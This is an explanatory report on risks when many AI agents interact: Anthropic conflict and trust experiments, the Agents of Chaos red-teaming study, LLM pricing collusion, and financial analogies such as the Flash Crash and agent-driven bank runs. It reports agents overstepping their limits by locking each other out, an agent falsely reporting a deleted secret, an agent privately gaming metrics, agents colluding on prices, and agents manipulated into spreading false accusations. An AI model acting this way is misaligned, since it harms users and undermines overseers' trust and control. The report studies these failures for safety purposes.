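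With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of accounts, shut down one another's programs and disguised their own. A lone agent with the same instructions would have had no rival, so an ordinary single-agent test would not have revealed this behavior.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed on a truce, or the fight continued until time ran out. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended in force or without a settlement, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models reached a settlement within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce.

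Many of the successful groups cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide. Opus 4.8 agents also apologised to one another. But counting only final outcomes misses harm done along the way. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and later undid what it had done. If the program had been a hospital's booking system, patients might have been unable to use it in the meantime. Anthropic concludes that the ability to make peace doesn't simply rise with other capabilities, since a more capable agent can also use force sooner.

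Agents may also reach a truce that differs from what their users wanted. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which language made the program run fastest and to let the winner take over. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language, and in its private reasoning it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions, which ended the fight but settled a question that the users should have decided.

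The fight was also possible because each agent had enough control over the machine to lock out the others. A company could prevent much of the damage by withholding that control. The agents would still have incompatible instructions, but they would have to stop or ask somebody.

### When to believe another agent

Agents in a group also have to decide whose information to rely on, and they can trust one another too much or too little. Anthropic ran a separate test for each mistake.

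In the test of too much trust, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts. The scouts reported overlapping parts of the truth, but one lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered, so its reports eventually contradicted the honest ones. Anthropic didn't tell the agent that any scout might be unreliable.

As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models generally came closer to the results of an ideal listener, which ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. The scouts followed a script, so the test measured one agent in a simulated group. Developers could therefore add similar tests to their usual evaluations without running a population of agents.

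In the test of too little trust, a real group of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. Suppose all four know three strengths of Ana and one of Ben, and each also knows one further strength of Ben's that the others don't. Each agent prefers Ana because it knows three of her strengths and only two of Ben's, but together they know five of Ben's. The group will choose correctly only if its members mention what they alone know and the others take it seriously.

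Anthropic ran 400 such discussions with each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

This experiment gives the clearest comparison between an agent and a group of any of Anthropic's experiments, because the model and the facts were the same in both cases. But it measures good judgement, and poor judgement is harmful only in some decisions. Anthropic acknowledges that human groups make the same mistake, and it didn't test people on these tasks. A company could easily fix this among its own agents by giving all the facts to one of them, but agents from different companies may have good reasons to keep their information private.

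Making agents more sceptical in general would protect them against the lying scout, but a group might then dismiss the one member with the decisive fact. People face the same trade-off, and Anthropic points out that they rely on institutions to manage it. Courts, for example, discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness.

### Agents of Chaos

Whereas Anthropic's agents worked on set tasks, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, let twenty AI researchers interact freely with six live agents for two weeks and encouraged them to look for weaknesses. The six agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a model memory, tools and access to messaging services. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had their own email accounts, could run programs on their own virtual machines, and shared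 chat channels with people and, in some cases, with one another.

Seven of the paper's eleven main cases needed only one agent, so testers could have found such faults without a second one. One agent gave a stranger records of 124 emails. The same agent wiped its own email setup to protect another person's secret, then reported that the secret was gone although the message was still in the mailbox. A different agent refused to reveal a social security number, then forwarded the whole email that contained it. These agents had wide access and no reliable way to tell whose instructions they should follow.

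In another case, a researcher posing as an agent's owner told it to warn everyone about a dangerous person. The accusation was false, but the agent emailed its whole contact list. Other agents were involved only as possible recipients. They might have spread the story further, but the first agent did the damage without them.

Two kinds of failure did depend on having several agents. A researcher asked two agents to respond to each other's messages, and they continued for at least nine days, even designing their own system for coordinating. They used only about 60,000 tokens, compared with the 27 million that Anthropic's 45 agents used to search for software flaws. But neither agent had a reason to stop, and some owners might not notice such an exchange for a long time. In a related incident, an agent mistook its own messages in a shared channel for those of a twin and posted its source code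 to compare itself with the supposed twin.

Bad influence also spread between agents. A researcher persuaded one agent to adopt a set of rules that the researcher could later change, and the agent then tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the rules with another agent without being asked. Testing the first agent alone could have revealed that it was easy to manipulate, but not how far the influence would spread.

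Contact between agents sometimes made them safer. A researcher asked both Claude agents to move some files. One refused and the other complied. When they later discussed the requests, the agent that had refused warned that they looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and the other agreed to stop. Their different responses slightly weaken the case that copies always act alike, since both agents ran on the same model.

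Agreement can be misleading, however. In another case, both Claude agents rejected a message claiming that somebody had taken over their owner's account. They were right, but they had checked by asking that account, which an impostor would have controlled. Each then treated the other's agreement as further confirmation, although both had relied on the same weak evidence.

Shapira and colleagues looked for possible failures and did not estimate how common they were. They also didn't repeat the cases with isolated agents. The study therefore gives strong evidence that individual agents were easy to exploit, but weaker evidence about how much being in a group adds to the risk.

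### Moltbook

The laboratory's agents also had access to Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents. Shapira and colleagues report that Moltbook had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening. Agents with many different owners could meet there, which makes it closer to wide deployment than any of Anthropic's experiments.

Ash, the agent that had wiped its email setup, wrote a long Moltbook post about the episode. Soon afterwards, an agent from outside the laboratory put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The accusation was misleading, because the person the secret belonged to had asked Ash to delete it. Ash also published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. The harm in these cases was minor, but the accusation shows how an agent's reputation can suffer among agents its owner has never heard of.

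It is much less clear how often Moltbook's agents acted on their own initiative. The number of registrations doesn't show how many people owned the agents, how many of the agents were active, or who decided what they posted. Ash wrote about the email episode because its owner had asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. A person can also dictate a post word for word, and readers may be unable to tell that post from one the agent wrote itself.

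The laboratory's experience suggests that people had a large part in it. OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default, so the agent has 48 chances a day to act without a new instruction. But the scheduled tasks often failed, and the agents usually waited for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act independently. People started most of the agents' actions and had to set up the connection to Moltbook by hand. Six agents are too few to represent millions, though, and other owners may have had better software or given their agents more freedom.

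Even people who work with agents can mistake human activity for agent activity. One owner in the study shut an agent down because it seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation with another agent, but a person had been prompting the two every few messages.

Human direction makes Moltbook weaker evidence that agents form communities by themselves, but the network can still cause harm. The agent that sent the false warning about a dangerous person also tried to publish it on Moltbook, and failed only because the network had temporarily suspended its account. If thousands of other agents had repeated the accusation, the harm to its victim would have been much the same whether a person or an agent had started it. To separate human direction from the agents' own behavior, researchers would need records of which posts followed an owner's instruction, which followed a scheduled check, and which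 replied to another agent.

### How far the experiments apply elsewhere

Researchers arranged the settings for all of these experiments. Anthropic gave its three agents goals that they could not all achieve, and Shapira and colleagues invited people to cause trouble. The results therefore can't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. But the conditions are plausible. Two departments of a company can easily give their agents conflicting instructions, and an agent with a public email address will eventually receive messages from strangers with bad intentions.

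Using identical copies is a more serious limitation, because it could bias the results in either direction. Some decision theorists argue that copies should find it easier to cooperate because, as Hammond and colleagues explain, an agent facing a near-copy can expect it to make the same choice, and so should choose whatever would be best if both did it. But similarity hasn't always helped in practice. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. The agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, even though they could communicate. Agents from different developers might be less likely to make the same mistake at once, but they might also find it harder to predict one another and agree on a truce.

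The best reason for optimism is that newer models are improving. Mythos 5 did far better than older models at ending conflicts and at using facts that only one member of a group knew. If this trend continues, some of these failures may be temporary. But better reasoning alone would not change the outcome in the advertising example, because the agents there already calculate their best choices without error. Better communication or different permissions might change it.

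New models will also have to deal with old ones, since many owners will keep using the agents they already have. A truce requires every agent to agree, so the high success rate among copies of Mythos 5 is weak evidence about what would happen if one of them shared a machine with two agents running on Sonnet 4.6.

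## What do markets show about automated systems reacting to one another?

Financial markets have the longest record of automated systems with different owners interacting. Trading firms ran such systems years before language-model agents existed. Most of the older programs followed simple rules, but their failures are unusually well understood because regulators could find out afterwards who had traded what and when.

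### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

The market was fragile before the crash began. Investors were worried about Greek government debt. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, and the value of standing offers to buy it had fallen by more than half since the morning. At 2:32 p.m., an investment fund began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Its program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

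Volume is a poor measure of how much buyers want, so the 9% rule is less cautious than it looks. A program that follows it sells less when trading slows, but it can also sell more when demand hasn't risen. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If other programs then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000 a minute, the program sells 4,500, although no new buyer has arrived.

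That afternoon, high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very quickly and hold little for long, bought many of the fund's first contracts. From 2:41 they sold to reduce their holdings, and the price fell by about 3% in four minutes. Volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders dealt largely with one another. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Meanwhile, traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

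At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The contract had lost more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

Individual shares had no such pause, and some of the strangest prices appeared after the E-mini had started to recover. Many firms' systems had automatically stopped trading because prices looked wrong, which left few real offers to buy. Some sell orders met only "stub quotes", placeholder offers at absurd prices that dealers posted because a rule required them to always quote a price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for a cent. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Most prices were back to normal by about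 3 p.m.

### The dispute over causes

The regulators treated the fund's sale as the trigger. An earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours, while this one took about 20 minutes. But the fund had sold only about 35,000 contracts when trading paused, and it sold the other 40,000 as prices were recovering. The program's later selling didn't stop the recovery, so the sale alone can't explain the crash.

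In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They classified 16 of the more than 15,000 trading accounts as high-frequency traders and found that these traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. They concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash, although their trading added to it. Anyone who had watched one of these programs on an ordinary day would have seen much the same behaviour as during the crash. The difference was in the market, which had a very large seller and few buyers during the crash.

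In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with manipulating the E-mini market. He had used a program to "spoof" the market, posting large orders and cancelling them before anyone could accept them, to give a false impression of supply. He pleaded guilty the following year. Sarao was spoofing on the day of the crash but switched the program off a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, found little support for the theory that he caused the crash. They thought the fund's large order and market conditions that day were enough to explain it.

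These accounts differ mainly in how much weight they give each participant, and in all of them the crash is hard to explain without feedback between programs. Banning one reckless program would have solved the problem if that program had been enough to cause the crash, but if the crash required several programs that each behaved normally, the remaining programs could still form a similar loop with another one after the ban.

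### How sellers keep prices high without an agreement

Programs can also react to one another in a steady way that profits their owners. Suppose n shops sell the same product and check each other's prices every round. If they all charge the price a monopolist would choose, they share a profit of π per round. A shop that slightly undercuts the others takes nearly all of π for one round. After that, the others cut their prices to cost and nobody makes a profit.

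Let δ be the value that a shop places on a dollar in the next round compared with a dollar now. Keeping the price high is worth

π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π/[n(1 − δ)]

which is at least as much as the one-off gain of π when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With two shops, δ has to be at least 0.5, and with eight it has to be at least 0.875. These thresholds are easy to meet when prices change often, because a dollar in an hour is worth almost as much as a dollar now. If rivals respond within the hour, a shop that undercuts them gains only an hour's extra sales. The shops don't have to discuss anything, but each has to expect the others to retaliate.

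This calculation shows that high prices can last, without showing that a program would ever learn to set them. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested that in simulation. In their main case, two programs sold similar products and chose from 15 prices each round. Each kept a table Q with its estimate of the long-run profit from every price p, given the pair of prices s from the round before. After earning a profit π and reaching a new pair of prices s′, it updated one entry:

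Q(s, p) ← (1 − α)Q(s, p) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and the maximum is over the prices p′ available next. The program usually chose the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes chose a price at random, less often as time went on. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and could not communicate.

Calvano and colleagues measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the programs captured, so 0% means full competition and 100% means a perfect cartel. In a typical experiment with 1,000 repetitions, the programs averaged 85%. In that market, this meant each firm earned about 44% more than it would have under competition. The average fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

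To check whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn how to compete, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. The initial cut was usually unprofitable, so the programs had learned the retaliation that the simple theory requires.

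The programs took about 850,000 rounds on average to learn to cooperate, though. A shop that changed its price every hour would need about 97 years to go through that many. Firms could train their programs in a simulation first, but a program that learned to cooperate with a simulated rival might not cooperate with a real one.

### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) studies petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers had no list of which stations used the software, so they looked for stations whose behaviour changed abruptly in at least two of three ways: how often they changed prices, by how much, and how quickly they responded to a rival's change.

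Petrol stations may adopt pricing software because their margins are already changing, which makes it hard to tell whether adoption caused a change in margins. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption across a station's brand to predict its own adoption, reasoning that a decision at headquarters has little to do with conditions at one station. In their 2020 working paper, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 9% on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby.

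Stronger evidence comes from places with exactly two stations, where margins did not change if only one station adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. If the software had only helped each station understand its customers, stations without competitors should have gained too, but they did not. The rise took about a year to appear, which fits programs (or their owners) slowly learning that price cuts don't raise profits.

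The 28% increase applies to the station's margin. If a station makes 8 cents on a litre that costs €1.40, a 28% increase in that margin adds about 2 cents, or 1.6%, to the price. A driver would have difficulty noticing this, but the total loss across a country is large. The study's main weakness is that the researchers inferred which stations used the software and couldn't inspect it, so they can't show exactly how it kept margins up.

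### Pricing agents that use language models

Language models learn something about business in training, so they may not need 850,000 rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put agents running on GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, into a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues had used. Before each round, each agent read the recent prices and profits and its own notes from earlier rounds, then set a price and wrote new notes.

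Within 300 rounds, pairs of agents settled on prices above the competitive level, although their instructions only told them to seek long-run profit. Small changes in the wording of the instructions changed how far prices rose. The agents' notes suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid starting a price war. A company's agent could therefore collude even if a lawyer would find its instructions harmless.

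Anthropic ran a similar game in 2026 with groups of three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. They all bought the product at the same wholesale price. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, one agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents matched prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

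The second result is more worrying because banning messages between agents would not prevent it. But matching prices are ambiguous evidence of collusion. Fierce competition between sellers of identical goods also produces them, because any shop that charges more loses its customers. Collusion keeps prices further above cost than competition does, but Anthropic doesn't report that gap, the agents' profits, or how many games it ran. It is also odd that Anthropic's agents betrayed one another in the prisoner's dilemma, where the temptation is much like the temptation to undercut a rival. Whether agents cooperate seems to depend on details of the setting that nobody has yet identified.

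### A bank run in nine minutes

Automated reactions could also drain a bank's deposits. In a speech in Milan in November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that customers' AI agents might move money as soon as they detect a better interest rate or signs of trouble at a bank. If many customers used similar agents, a run could unfold in minutes, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026).

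Suppose 10,000 businesses each keep $1 million at a sound bank, and 3,000 of them let an agent manage the money. The bank has $1.5 billion in cash and can raise another $500 million an hour by selling or pledging securities. One morning, a rival bank raises its interest rate by half a percentage point.

That is enough for 300 of the agents to move their customers' money, and each earns its customer an extra $5,000 a year. The bank has now lost 3% of its deposits. Another 900 agents treat any loss above 2% as a sign of trouble, so they leave, and the loss reaches 12%. The remaining 1,800 agents have a threshold of 10%, so they leave next. If each wave takes three minutes, the agents have asked to withdraw $3 billion within nine minutes.

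Each agent served its customer well. The first 300 found a better rate, and the later ones protected businesses that might have been unable to pay their staff if they had left their money in the bank. A test of a single agent would have shown the bank losing 0.01% of its deposits.

What ruins the bank is the speed. If customers withdraw an amount W at a steady rate over a time T, and the bank starts with cash C and raises more at a rate r, it can pay everyone as long as

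T ≥ (W − C)/r

which here is ($3 billion − $1.5 billion) / $500 million an hour, or three hours.

| Time over which $3 billion leaves | Money the bank can find | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | $1.58 billion | $1.42 billion |
| 1 hour | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 2 hours | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 3 hours | $3 billion | None |

The outcome also depends on how much the agents' triggers for withdrawing differ. If the 900 agents in the second wave had waited for a loss of 4%, the run would have stopped at $300 million. Agents running on one model would be more likely to have similar triggers, so their withdrawals would be more correlated and a run would be less likely to stop early.

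The example leaves out several protections. A sound bank may be able to borrow from the central bank. US deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, so small savers have less reason to withdraw their money. Banks also don't publish their deposits minute by minute, so agents would have to rely on clues such as the share price.

Bank runs had already become very fast without AI agents. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it on the morning of 10 March. Most of its deposits were too large for insurance to cover in full, and its customers could spread the news and move money by phone. An AI agent would save only the hours that people spend hearing the news and deciding what to do, but a bank might need those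 hours to raise cash.

### What central banks have seen and what they fear

In a speech in Milan (*Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, 2026), Federal Reserve Governor Barr warned that traders who relied on a few models trained on overlapping data might react to news in the same way, EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reported. He thought a shared flaw or manipulated data could then disrupt whole markets, but added that traders did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously.

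The only thing Barr reported as already happening was that large banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without any way to confirm that the customers had agreed. He didn't name the banks or say how often this happened, and he was speaking for himself rather than for the Federal Reserve.

Barr had already made the trading argument in February 2025, when he said that widespread generative AI could lead to herding and concentrated risk (RegReport, *Fed top supervisor urges approach of ‘agility, flexibility’ by regulators*, 2025). That November, his colleague Lisa Cook said in *A Policymaker’s View Of Financial Stability* (2025) that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease stability.

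About 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report, published three days before Barr's Milan speech, named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. But CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, reported that they pointed to cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies and the chance that disappointing AI profits would bring down share prices. All of these could happen without agents reacting to one another, so the 87% is weak evidence that people in finance expect another Flash Crash.

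The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says recent incidents showed how hard it is to control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics". Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's reasoning about deposits is similar to Barr's, in that agents could speed up withdrawals even if each one works as intended. The Bank considers the current use of agents in the most important financial functions to be limited.

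In a survey of 196 financial firms by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 80% used agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, start payments or make decisions about customers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). But the firms already share suppliers. The three largest model providers accounted for 54% of the firms' relationships with model providers, and the three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79% of relationships with companies of that kind.

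The survey is less reassuring about bank runs than about trading, because the agents in Barr's scenario belong to customers and a survey of financial firms wouldn't count them. Some firms have begun to restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts, which gives the firms some control over those agents.

The Bank of England also described a real case in which similar strategies added to a market move. Hedge funds had borrowed heavily to make similar trades in government bonds, and market intelligence suggested that their selling contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs in 2026, though the effects on other markets were limited. The Bank did not blame AI. Similar strategies can cause trouble whether people or AI systems choose them, so any estimate of the harm from AI trading would have to account for the harm that such strategies cause without AI.

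The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has concentrated on what each firm should do. In a June 2026 report, it warned that the risks from highly autonomous agents "can materialise at great speed" and that people may be unable to undo an agent's actions. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) lists among the dangers unauthorised actions and reward hacking (scoring well on a goal without doing what the designers wanted), both of which can occur with one agent. The board proposed voluntary practices for firms. These could prevent many such faults, but they would not necessarily have stopped the run in the example, because every agent there worked as intended.

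So far, most of the observed harm from automated systems reacting to one another has come from older, simpler programs, in the Flash Crash and probably at German petrol stations. No central bank has reported a market crash or bank run caused by language-model agents. To learn more before one happens, the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are running Project Logos, which puts AI agents in charge of investments in simulated markets.

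### Circuit breakers

The five-second pause in the E-mini was a circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading when prices move too far or too fast. An exchange can apply it without knowing which program is at fault or how any of them works, so it is useful against failures in which every participant is behaving normally. The lock on the hospital's rota would work the same way.

A pause in trading interrupts the feedback between programs and gives slower buyers time to decide that prices have fallen too far. The E-mini recovered right after its pause, which is good evidence that pauses can work, but this is only one case, and nobody knows what would have happened without the pause.

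US exchanges introduced circuit breakers for the whole stock market after the crash of October 1987. These did not trip in the Flash Crash because the Dow Jones index fell about 9%, less than the 10% required. Under current rules, trading generally halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Separate limits now cover sudden moves in individual shares. The market-wide rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread.

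Badly designed circuit breakers can make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. The market hit both limits on the first trading day and again three days later, this time within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the scheme that week. Because the limits were close together, traders probably hurried to sell before the second one trapped them. A three-hour delay on large withdrawals could cause a similar rush at a bank. It would save the bank in the example unless customers expected the delay and told their agents to withdraw earlier.

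Circuit breakers also do nothing about slow harm. Petrol margins that creep up over a year never move fast enough to trigger a halt.

Safeguards that act while systems are running may also come too late when the harm is permanent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary theoretical paper by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, argues that monitoring or intervening while agents are running cannot change the chance of an irreversible disaster. In its model, only measures taken beforehand can, such as removing a dangerous ability or reducing dependence on a shared model. The result depends heavily on the assumption that no reviewer can intercept the irreversible action. This does not always hold, since a bank that holds large payments for approval can sometimes stop one before it becomes final. The paper's numbers are only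 illustrative, and it leaves fitting the model to real data for later.

### Why markets are easier to protect than other settings

The E-mini traded on one exchange, so a single pause stopped all trading in it. Shares, which traded in many places with no common pause, had the most extreme prices. Agents that work through email, code repositories and company software are more like the share market, and often have no shared venue at all. A website can block the agents that visit it, but they can continue elsewhere.

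An exchange can also watch an obvious quantity, the price. A fall of 5% in five minutes is unusual, and a computer can detect it without understanding the cause. It is much harder to choose a number that would have revealed the false accusation that one agent emailed to its whole contact list, or the dispute among Anthropic's three programming agents. Heavy message traffic might indicate an attack or a busy day.

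After the Flash Crash, exchanges could cancel the worst trades because they had a record of each one and the power to reverse it. Some harms that AI agents could cause, such as leaking a document, can't be reversed. Stopping the agents can also be harmful if a hospital or power company depends on them.

Finally, regulators could demand records from trading firms and exchanges, and the exchange's data linked every E-mini trade to an account. Even so, the official report took almost five months, and prosecutors took nearly five years to charge Sarao. The researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had a similar advantage, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI and it had kept their transcripts. If the agents had belonged to a thousand companies, investigators would have had to identify those companies, if they could, and ask each one for its part of the record.

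## Could these effects add up to a catastrophe?

The kind of catastrophe that worries many AI researchers would be permanent, unlike the Flash Crash, after which most share prices recovered within half an hour. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three such outcomes: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people cannot recover, and disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose any real influence over their future. A disaster that killed millions of people would not count as any of these if the survivors could rebuild.

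Sienicki and Sienicki also want separate evidence for each step between the first failure and the permanent outcome. Showing that an AI-assisted attack could black out a country does not show that the blackout would spread, that repairs would fail everywhere, or that scattered populations would all die. No route from wide deployment to catastrophe meets this standard yet, but the steps with weak evidence differ from route to route.

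### Many people trying

Wide deployment increases the number of people who could use AI to attempt something terrible. Suppose N people each attempt a mass-casualty attack, independently, and each has a probability p of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With 100,000 people and a p of 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, as it was for a harmful answer among 100,000 queries. When p is small, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), so the result depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number of successes. Having ten times as many attackers would therefore have about the same effect as making each attacker ten times as likely to succeed, and either would raise the chance to more than 99.99%. A developer can learn something about p by testing a model, but not about N.

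The formula is sound, but its inputs are guesses. Nobody knows how many people would attempt mass murder if it became easier, though they are surely a tiny fraction of AI's users. And p combines the chances of success at several steps. If an attack takes five steps and an untrained person has a one in ten chance at each, p is 1 in 100,000. A model that made two of the steps certain would raise p to 1 in 1,000, but the other three would be as hard as before. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan list some of the steps that would remain for a biological attack: obtaining materials, getting access to specialised equipment, and applying skills that people learn mainly by practice. If synthetic biology companies screened their orders better, the materials would be harder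 to obtain, whatever AI can do.

The attempts would also not be independent if everyone relied on the same model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model's plan works at all. If it does, each person who follows it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success; otherwise, nobody can succeed. Each person's overall chance is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to about 1%. If the plan does work, though, about a hundred attacks would succeed. Sharing a model would make disaster rarer but much larger, as it did for the thousand firms whose AI systems all failed on the same day.

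Differences in skill affect the total risk less than one might expect. If ten of the 100,000 people have a one in ten chance and the rest have none, the chance of at least one success is 65%. But the best defence would be quite different, because the police would have to find those ten people, and a safeguard that stopped only beginners would achieve nothing.

Finally, people learn from earlier attempts. Suppose the 100,000 attempts are spread evenly over ten years, and defenders learn enough in the first year to cut p by 90% for the other nine. The chance of at least one success falls to 17%. Attackers can learn too, and one who published a working method could raise p for other attackers.

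### Defenders and the open-model lag

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders can gain from the spread of AI too. They give the example of fuzzers, programs that feed software a stream of unusual inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download one, but they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they are testing. The transition to an internet full of automated attacks was still rough. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that, for a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

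They expect the next transition to be rough too, with schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. An attacker can start using a new model the day it appears, while a hospital may need a budget, an approval and a time when it can shut systems down without disrupting care before it can replace vulnerable software. Slow adoption by organisations therefore favours the attacker here, although it is reassuring in many other contexts.

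How long defenders have depends partly on the open-model lag, the delay before an open-weight model can match the best proprietary one. Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Suppose the lag is four months and a developer gives defenders its new model on the first day. A software company that fixes its flaws in one month is ready in time, but a hospital that needs ten months is exposed for six months. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restricting access gives defenders little extra time, so governments should use it to strengthen the weakest organisations.

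The lag for hacking or biology could be longer or shorter than the general lag. If it is a few months for hacking, people could download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra by early 2027. The developer could not withdraw the model once people had downloaded it, so any increase in N would last.

Many attempts could therefore plausibly lead to a large disaster, and the mathematics is the least doubtful part of that argument. The argument that they could cause extinction is much weaker, because one successful attempt would also have to overcome every later effort to contain it. A contagious pathogen might do that, but an attack on a power grid would almost certainly leave other grids working and people able to repair the damaged one.

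### Institutions that receive more than they can read

Wide deployment can also do damage that nobody intends. Journals, courts and complaints departments rely on the effort of writing to limit how much they have to read. AI removes much of the effort of writing but less of the effort of checking.

A modest increase can be enough to cause trouble. Suppose an office can handle 100 cases a day, and cases arrive at random. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time in days to deal with a case is

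1 / (capacity − arrivals)

At 80 arrivals a day, a case takes a twentieth of a day. At 99, it takes a whole day, so increasing the number of cases by less than a quarter makes the delay 20 times as long. Above 100, the backlog grows without limit.

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, had this problem soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to the legal scholar Noam Kolt, the site received ChatGPT answers that looked reliable but were often wrong. People could produce them in enormous numbers, and the site couldn't check each one, so it banned all answers written by ChatGPT.

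The maintainers of curl, free software that transfers data on billions of devices, had similar trouble with security reports. Since 2019, they had paid more than $100,000 in rewards for 87 confirmed flaws. More than 15% of reports used to be valid, but in 2025 fewer than 5% were, so the maintainers had to read at least three times as many reports to find each real flaw. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, ended the rewards in January 2026, largely because of poor reports, many of them written with AI.

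Peer review may be failing less visibly. In late 2025, Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had written 21% of the roughly 76,000 reviews for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 1% of the submitted papers. Detectors make mistakes, and Pangram has an interest in the result. But if the estimate is even roughly right, many overloaded reviewers coped by handing the job of checking to AI. Institutions are less likely to notice this than a backlog, because the reviews still arrive on time even when they contain little judgement.

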